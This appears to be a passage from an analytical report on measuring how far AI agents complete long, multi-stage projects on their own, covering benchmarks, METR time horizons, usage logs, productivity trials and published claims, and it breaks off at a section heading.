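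*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects collected from people with varied backgrounds. The agents work in a simulated world with 70 web applications and can run code. Later subtasks depend on decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones. For example, a project might be to plan a family holiday, where the dates affect the cost of the flights and therefore how much money is left for the hotel. Some projects take thousands of steps.

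Programs check the final state of the applications, and graders assess the files using rubrics. The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks in a minimal scaffold and 38.5% in a more elaborate one. No combination of model and scaffold completed any project.

Completing none of the 32 projects is not very surprising when the success rate per subtask is 38.5%. At that rate, an agent would complete fewer than 1% of projects with five independent subtasks, even if no errors carried over from one subtask to the next. The sample is also small. Even an agent that could complete 9% of similar projects would have about a one in twenty chance of completing none of the 32.

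A separate comparison gives better evidence that single-task scores are misleading. Chua gave agents some of the same subtasks on their own, scored by the same criteria, and they did substantially better than they did within the complete projects. A firm that multiplied the separate scores together would therefore overestimate how many projects the agents complete, unless something else offset the difference.

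The agents may have done worse inside projects because they were working from their own faulty results, or because they lost track of what they were doing over thousands of steps. Researchers could separate these causes by replacing the agent's earlier files with correct ones partway through a project and changing nothing else. If faulty results were the main cause, a firm could solve much of the problem by checking the agent's work between stages.

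The grading is also demanding, averaging 195 criteria per project. If a project must meet all of them, an agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each one would complete only 14% of projects. Someone planning a holiday would probably forgive one or two small faults, but an agent that fails most of the subtasks is probably making larger mistakes.

### Simulated workdays

Agents have done much better in *ORGWorld*, which has 56 simulated companies. In each one, the agent works through a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It must handle routine duties and run a project across departments whose subtasks only colleagues can complete. New events during the day require it to change its priorities.

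An agent solves a workday only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

This is good evidence that the best agents can complete long, varied work under all-or-nothing grading. It also shows the risk of generalising from an average model. If a workday had ten independent duties, Fable 5.2 would need a 96% success rate on each duty to get its result, while a model that succeeded at 85% of duties would complete only 20% of workdays. A firm that tested both models on single duties might think they were nearly interchangeable.

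The difference from *HandsOffBench* has several possible explanations. The benchmarks use different tasks and criteria, and a handbook of company procedures may spare the agent a lot of planning. The agent can probably also fail at some routine duties without affecting the others. The simulated colleagues follow scripts written by the benchmark's designers, as *CoworkerBench* points out, and real colleagues may be less predictable.

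A workday is also not quite a project. Liu and colleagues, who built DeliverBench, count a task as a staged project if it has separate subtasks in which the agent has to use its own earlier output, not merely if it ends in several files. *ORGWorld* includes dependent steps, but its days are separate. If an agent had an independent 69.6% chance of solving each day, it would get through a five-day week without a failure about 16% of the time. It might do better if it could correct Monday's mistakes on Tuesday, or worse if it didn't notice them.

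### How METR measures a time horizon

METR relates an agent's success to how long a task takes people, rather than dividing a project into stages. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. The agent then attempts each task six times,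 and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from ten to twenty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. METR's horizon is therefore the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

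For example, with a horizon of 27 hours and an invented β of 0.6, an agent would complete 90% of two-hour tasks and 74% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 5.4 hours.

### The results of November 2026

METR first found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

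METR needed the new tasks because agents had become too capable for the old ones. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Agents did worse when METR asked for judgement. In one test, they had to design new evaluations of AI models for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar".

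*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that METR has only a few of these tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly agents will improve at them. Many project stages depend on this sort of judgement, such as choosing what to build or deciding whether a surprising result is real. A rising horizon on checkable tasks can't show whether an agent is ready for those stages.

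### A 27-hour task and a 27-hour project

An agent with a 27-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, or about three working days, so the figure doesn't mean that it can complete most projects of that length. The hours measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

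Those failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR examined a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm with a single unfamiliar project can't tell in advance which group the project belongs to.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so people can start them without knowing a company's history. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "27-hour" task much sooner, so the horizon may overstate how many hours of an experienced employee's time the agent replaces.

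Even METR's tests on real software projects avoided part of this problem. For the 2025 study of code that passed tests but wasn't ready to merge, METR used open-source projects where all discussion is public, and set up a working development environment for each task. In a company, an important requirement may be in a private email, and the agent may have to request access before it can run anything.

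A 27-hour project can also be a series of shorter tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many projects are partly like this, with separate documents to write or screens to design. Each part may be easy for an agent, but it still has to get all of them right and make them fit together.

Extrapolating to longer projects is riskier still. Multiplying stages amounts to assuming a constant chance of failure for each hour of human work, in which case success halves with every extra 27 hours. METR's logistic curve falls much more slowly for long tasks. Here are both forecasts for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, using the same invented β of 0.6:

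| Human working time | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 90% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 74% | 81% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 270 hours | 12% | 0.1% |

The two forecasts are close for tasks of up to a day, so results on short tasks would not easily show which is right. For a project of 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), one forecast is 120 times the other. Only tests on projects of about that length could settle which forecast is right.

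### Freelance projects with no time horizon

Both forecasts assume that success falls as work gets longer. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index by grouping projects according to how many hours each had taken the professional. The agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased.

Fitting a meaningful time horizon to the index is therefore impossible. If success doesn't change with length, β is zero and the curve is flat, so it never crosses 50%. If success rises with length, β is negative, and the formula absurdly predicts that the agent will do best on the longest projects.

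Whether an agent can complete a task seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how long it would take a person. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and testing a real-time game as examples of work that is quick for a skilled person but beyond current agents. Yet agents can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

This finding is a convincing warning against using hours alone, but it has limits. In July 2026, the best agent completed only 38 of the 240 projects, so chance could hide a small fall in success as projects get longer. The freelancers also reported their hours from memory, and errors in those figures would blur any real relationship. Length could still matter within one kind of work. A ten-minute animation is probably harder for an agent than a ten-second one, but the average won't show this if longer projects in the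 index are more often of a type that suits agents. The Center for AI Safety itself accepts that longer tasks are harder for agents in specific fields such as coding.

Other benchmarks also suggest that a task's length is an unreliable guide to success. OpenAI found no correlation between success and price on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software tasks, although price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon in software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of screen work. Many projects in the index require graphical programs, which may be partly why their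 length predicts so little.

### Criticisms of the measure and METR's replies

METR agrees with much of the criticism. In January 2026, it published a list of limitations by one of the measure's main developers, who thinks many people overstate how precise the measure is (METR, 2026). For example, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the margin of error ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The developer sees little point in caring whether one model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than another's.

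The horizon estimates held up reasonably well when METR (2026) redid them for 14 models with new tasks and software. Most of the new results were within the earlier margins of error, but those margins are wide, so this is a fairly weak test.

The human times are another source of error, especially for long tasks. Timing several people on a week-long task is expensive, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the November update are estimates. METR's author argues that such errors hardly affect the rate of growth, because the original tasks differed in length by a factor of about 10,000. This argument supports the long-run trend well, but it supports the 27-hour figure less. If METR had overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two, the true horizon would be nearer 14 hours. The author also agrees with a colleague that errors in the long tasks could have distorted METR's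 view of how much progress sped up in 2025.

A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's measure with horizons from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from models' scores on a different index, so part of the gap may come from that extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements.

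The data from OpenAI still support the main point. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help. A logistic curve through each pair of figures, taking the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
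| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon in October is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. It doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This difference may explain why people who look at the same agents disagree about how fast the agents are improving. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie far outside the two bands, although Faisal reports that Naam also got 16 minutes for OpenAI.

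Some of the difference may come from assignments that nobody could complete, such as an experiment that needs data the company doesn't have, an objection Naam discusses. In the earlier example with a 27-hour horizon, the 80% horizon was 5.4 hours. If 15% of assignments were impossible regardless of length, the agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then fall to 1.1 hours, even though the agent was no less able.

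OpenAI's figures also vary more by type of work than by task length. Agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The two length bands differed by only 11 percentage points in October.

METR's author expects scores on automatically graded tasks to overestimate performance at work. AI companies can train their models on any task with an automatic grader, so models get a lot of practice at such tasks. METR could avoid this problem only by making its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard. The three measures on which Epoch AI detected an acceleration in progress were also mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so other work may not have sped up as much.

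Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's author disagrees that firms can automate every task shorter than an agent's time horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon. Because METR's tasks involved no back-and-forth with a person, the author thinks there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives.

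The author still defends the horizon as a way to track the rate of progress on software and research tasks, but warns that doubling it doesn't double the work automated. An agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To calculate the labour saved, METR would have to record how long people spend working with the agent, for example from screen recordings or coding tool logs.

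## What do records of real use show about autonomy?

People now give agents tasks that would take a person hours, but they still choose the work, decide most of the approach and correct the results. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 agents finished without human help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in the interactive coding sessions it studied. Neither company followed projects from the first request to the client's acceptance.

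Records of real use show which tasks people give agents, when they step in and what they have to redo. In a benchmark, by contrast, the designers choose the tasks and usually nobody interrupts the agent. But records of use can miss failures. If an agent breaks a spreadsheet, the user may close the window and repair the file by hand, and the log may look much like the log of a successful session. The company that sells the agent often holds the logs, so outsiders can't check how it told successes from failures.

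### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's study of Claude Code measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn, as the study calls each such stretch, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and has fallen somewhat since.

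Running time is a poor measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same job in less time, and a stuck agent can run for a long time. It also can't be compared with METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people.

By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. Users who had run fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had run 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving every step and instead watching for trouble, which seems plausible.

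Experienced users' 9% interruption rate applies to a single turn, so the chance of at least one interruption is higher over a whole session or project. If interruptions were independent, these users would interrupt at least once in 31% of four-turn sessions and 99% of 50-turn projects.

Counting interruptions also misses other ways people intervene. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, accounting for 35% of its stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and a user who picks one is directing the work. Some interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In 7% of interruptions, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step personally, such as testing or deployment. A fall in interruptions could therefore mean that agents have improved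 or that people want to do less of the work themselves.

Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so lighter supervision doesn't mean that agents are more reliable at complex work.

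Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence is that the longest turns lengthened gradually, without a jump at each new model, so users' habits probably limited the agents to some extent. But users may have had good reasons for caution, since a mistake in a live payment system, unlike one in a benchmark, can take days to fix. Turn length also doesn't show whether the agent would have done good work with more freedom.

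### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures more directly who makes the decisions, using the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions described earlier. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

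These two figures alone don't give people's share of all decisions, which also depends on how many decisions of each type a session contains. People would make 25% of all decisions if there were nine execution decisions for each planning decision, and 45% if there were equal numbers of each. An overall share would also give the choice of a file the same weight as the choice of what to build.

In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

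Anthropic's loosest measure of success counts sessions that at least partly achieved what the user wanted. Its strictest measure, verified success, requires full success and hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

| User's apparent expertise | At least partial success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 77% | 15% |
| Intermediate or higher | 91–92% | 28–33% |

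The measured success rate depends far more on the choice of measure than on the user's expertise. The first column includes unfinished work, and the second leaves out successes that left no hard evidence in the transcript, so the true share of successful sessions probably lies between them. Neither column shows what the agent did alone, since users steered it throughout. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code.

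Anthropic argues that knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, which supports the part about coding. The evidence on subject expertise is weaker, because the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a competent person could be rated a novice because the session went badly.

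The work people hand over has changed too. Over the seven months of the study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together roughly doubled to about 20%. Agents are taking part in late stages that the main software benchmarks leave out, but these shares don't measure how much of each stage agents complete on their own. A session in which Claude helps deploy a program may also include a person who decides when to release it and checks that it works.

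The study excludes sessions with no user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Those sessions are probably the most autonomous, so the study may understate how much agents do on their own.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of people who used the company's coding agent, Codex, in May 2026 asked it to do something that would take a person over an hour. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model estimated these times from a 0.1% sample of individual users.

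The percentages count people who made at least one such request, so long tasks could still be very rare. If every user made 100 requests and 0.3% of all requests were for more than eight hours of work, about 26% of users would make at least one request of that length. The figures also don't show how many of the long tasks Codex finished.

### What happens after the agent hands over its work

Session logs usually end before anyone knows whether the work was any good. Code repositories can supply some of the missing information because they record whether someone merged a change, how long the review took, and whether someone later reversed it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, makes a start on this by joining Claude Code's usage records to GitHub data.

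Even a merge rate can be misleading. As in ProjDevBench, a rate per submission counts failed attempts even when the change is later accepted. A person may also have repaired the code before merging it. Maintainers who accept little of an agent's work may stop giving it difficult tasks, which would raise its acceptance rate without any improvement in the agent.

Some faults appear only after acceptance. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, and keeps a public history of revisions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A count on the day of release would have included all seventeen as finished. Few firms publish a similar revision history for their software.

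### How much correction agents need

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 public recordings of people working with coding agents into repeatable tasks for testing agents. The agent being tested gets the code as it was and the user's first request. A language model plays the user, and after each of the agent's turns it either sends a message based on what the original user wanted or stays silent.

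An AI judge scores the final code against a rubric, and a run passes if it earns at least 85% of the marks. Wu and colleagues also count corrections:

user correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A nudge is a message that expresses doubt without stating that something is wrong. Two corrections and one nudge would therefore count as 2.2. Each of seven models attempted every task twice, and these are four of the results from June 2026:

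| Model | Single runs passed | Both runs passed | User correction per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Even the best model needed more than one correction per run on average, so 63% is a success rate with help. The share of runs that passed without correction could be much lower. The scoring is also somewhat harsh. The changes from the original sessions passed only 78% of the time, partly because the rubrics include steps that finished code can't show, such as explaining the cause of a bug to the user.

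Wu and colleagues emphasise that stronger models needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92 between pass rate and correction across the seven models. Part of this correlation comes from the test's design. The simulated user speaks up when the work is incomplete or off track, so an agent that does worse work will get more corrections. The finding is still useful to a firm because it means a stronger model saves people time during the work as well as producing better code.

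The simulated users are fairly convincing. When people compared a simulated session with a real one, they mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But unlike real users of Claude Code, the simulated user can't interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn.

The choice of sessions probably matters more. Wu and colleagues removed sessions in which the person had written most of the final change, and the agent had likely failed in many of these. They also removed sessions whose main result depended on deployment, private credentials or a live service. The remaining sessions mostly involve work that an agent had already made good progress on and could do without asking anyone for access.

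### Trials of time saved

Usage records can't show how long the work would have taken without an agent. A randomised trial can estimate this by assigning tasks at random to be done with or without AI. In early 2025, METR ran such a trial with experienced software developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the result is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that people who use AI are saving time.

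METR (2026) reported in February that the raw results of its follow-up contained some evidence of a speedup. After talking to participants, METR thought AI was likely helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but described its data as only very weak evidence of how much.

One problem was that METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes changed the mix of developers who took part. A trial also has to ask people to do some of their work without AI, and those who benefit most from agents have the strongest reason to refuse. If they do, the trial will underestimate the average benefit.

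Another problem is that some developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer spends an hour supervising three agents on three tasks. Each task takes an hour by the clock but an average of only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A trial that records an hour for each task would count three hours of the developer's work instead of one.

Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected this difference because people may use AI to quickly do tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

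METR also gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were so large. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable, but METR's trial had found a slowdown at about that time. The studies involved different people and measured different things, so both could be right, but a firm that wants to know how many hours it has saved shouldn't rely on a survey alone.

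### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that researchers gave to agents in their real work. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention.

In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with an updated method and estimates of success without intervention. The estimates were 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the rough time horizons above are based on them. If half of all successes on the longer tasks still involved help in October, agents would have completed about 70% of those tasks, 35% alone and 35% with help. The two reports used different methods, so this is just an illustration,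 but it shows how much a success rate can depend on whether it includes assisted work.

The success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could matter because success rates differ widely between types of work. Suppose researchers had delegated only the core engineering work of writing code to serve finished models, where agents succeeded 25% of the time, then switched 39% of their requests to monitoring training runs, where agents succeeded 79% of the time. The average would rise from 25% to 46% even if the agents hadn't improved. A shift that extreme is unlikely, and agents improved on many benchmarks over the same months, so better models probably explain part of the gain.

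OpenAI could separate the two causes by reporting success for a fixed mix of tasks, or by running the March model on a sample of October's requests.

In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. An agent that repeats a failed experiment all night adds as much running time as one that succeeds, so the 5.7 workdays don't mean that agents did the work of 5.7 people.

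People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced. That is weak evidence about who planned the research, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while a new program takes thousands of lines. The November report has better evidence from interviews, in which researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop" (careless machine-made work). When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people. But they said that Codex had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so the agents' role may be spreading into the earlier stages of research.

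### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study its research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR's staff there, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

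METR's main estimate uses an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

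The 80% rests on METR's judgement of internal evidence rather than a controlled experiment, because METR had no comparable version of Anthropic that worked without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers.

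Public data can't fully replace the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models alone could be explained by a single jump in the spring, with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of models that Anthropic hasn't released. The assessment is still more credible than a company's report on itself, because METR could see the internal data and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed some of it.

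Research can also get faster without becoming autonomous. If an experiment used to take a researcher ten hours and now takes five with an agent's help, the pace has doubled, but the researcher may still have been involved in every step. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speedup comes mainly from AI that assists researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

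Anthropic's own measure is easy to misread for the same reason. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the 26% includes tasks that people checked, corrected or finished. The measure sensibly weights tasks by how long they would take a person, although some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

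### Who wrote the code

Companies often describe their progress by how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of this code, while engineers direct and review it. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

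The share of code written by AI can be high even when people write as much code as before. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now merges 800, still writing 100 of them by hand. AI wrote 87.5% of the code, but the engineer spends as long writing as before and must also specify and review the other 700 lines.

Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If coding takes 40% of an engineer's hours and an agent does all of it instantly and perfectly, the other 60% remains, so the engineer can finish at most 1.67 times as many projects. Any time spent reviewing the agent's work lowers that limit. OpenAI notes that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort and become the new bottleneck.

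People can exceed this limit if they change how they work, for example by programming and running ten experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate how much a researcher's total output grows when coding agents produce eight times as much code. In every model, the gain from coding agents alone was more than twofold. The estimate assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the estimate should be lower. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

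The share of code written by an agent also doesn't show who decided what to build, who reviewed the result or who accepted responsibility for it. If people specified, tested and approved a program, an agent that wrote every line of it would have done only one stage of the project. An agent could also do most of the work of fixing a serious fault without writing any code, by finding the cause and working out the repair before a person types the one-line fix.

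Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude would get credit for the whole job if we counted only code, but a log of decisions would also show that the engineer decided whether to deploy the repair.

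## Which claims go beyond the evidence, and what study would support them?

Most public claims that agents run whole projects rest on evidence that agents take part in many stages, or on a few projects that went well. Sceptics have also gone beyond the evidence by understating what agents can do, often by quoting scores that newer agents have beaten. A study could show whether agents handle most stages in one type of work by following about 200 real projects from the first request until some months after delivery.

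### One stage read as the whole lifecycle

*Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code. In June, Stan (2026) put the figure at 80% in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026) applies the 90% to Claude's own code, which is presumably only part of what Anthropic writes. Whichever figure is right, it covers only implementation, which is one stage of the project lifecycle, so it can't be taken as the share of projects that agents run.

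Anthropic's own claims are often narrower than the headlines. In January, Anthropic's *Otto tendenze che definiscono come si realizza il software nel 2026* (2026) credited AI with "entire implementation workflows" but added that the leading organisations were keeping engineers involved. Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, quotes the manager of the Claude Code team: "Coding is no longer the bottleneck." If so, the bottleneck is probably another stage, and checking is a likely candidate because Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that manual checks still decide which code goes live.

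Forrester's *Agentic Software Development Takes The Lead* (2026) describes autonomous agents collaborating "across the entire software development lifecycle". Records of real use support this as a claim about which stages agents are used in, because people use them for deployment and monitoring as well as for coding. It is misleading only if readers take it to mean that agents finish those stages alone.

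### One success read as a general rule

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is one of the most detailed published accounts of a project built by agents. It describes a product that three engineers began in an empty repository in August 2025, with a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code, roughly 1,500 merged pull requests and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. Codex wrote the code, tests, documentation and release tools, and agents did almost all of the code review. Given a single prompt, Codex could reproduce a reported bug, fix it, test the fix in the running application and merge the change.

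This is strong evidence of stage coverage. But the engineers still chose what to build, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. They also spent every Friday cleaning up careless code until they found a way to have Codex do it.

Lopopolo estimates that the team needed about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, but no second team built the same product for comparison. The share of the work Codex completed unassisted is also unknown, because Lopopolo doesn't report how often the engineers corrected it. Lopopolo warns readers not to expect the same results elsewhere without a similar investment in the repository and its tools.

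Other accounts offer less detail. *From specification to production* (Kartik, 2026), written for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that agentic AI turned written requirements into a production-grade business platform in four weeks. This is a claim of full completion, at least from the requirements onwards. But four weeks is calendar time, which doesn't show how much human labour the project took. Five people working for four weeks would put in 20 weeks of labour. A single success is also weak evidence of the success rate. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any true rate above 2.5%, and firms are more likely to write about the projects that worked.

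Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, claimed on the day GPT-6 Astra launched that the model could "deploy and debug entire systems in one shot". Supporting that claim would require evidence of both full completion and a high unassisted share. The evidence is a list of the writers' own projects, including about a dozen tools for their own use and an "incomplete but functional" replacement for two commercial services that host code and websites. The writers don't say how many attempts they abandoned or how often they had to step in.

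The same model completed 8 of 101 assignments in *SWE-CoWork*. Both results can be true, because people who build tools for themselves already know what they want and can accept a rough version, while a developer working for a company with 26 colleagues usually can't accept one.

Claims based on personal experience can also go beyond the evidence. In an essay of 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." Quillette (2026) summarises the essay as a warning that other professions will follow software into mass unemployment. Shumer may well be right about his own job, but Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models the essay focused on, completed only 4.2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index that month. It solved 15 of 22 tasks that involved building software from exact specifications, so the essay's evidence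 applies far better to some programming work than to other professions.

### Partial credit read as completion

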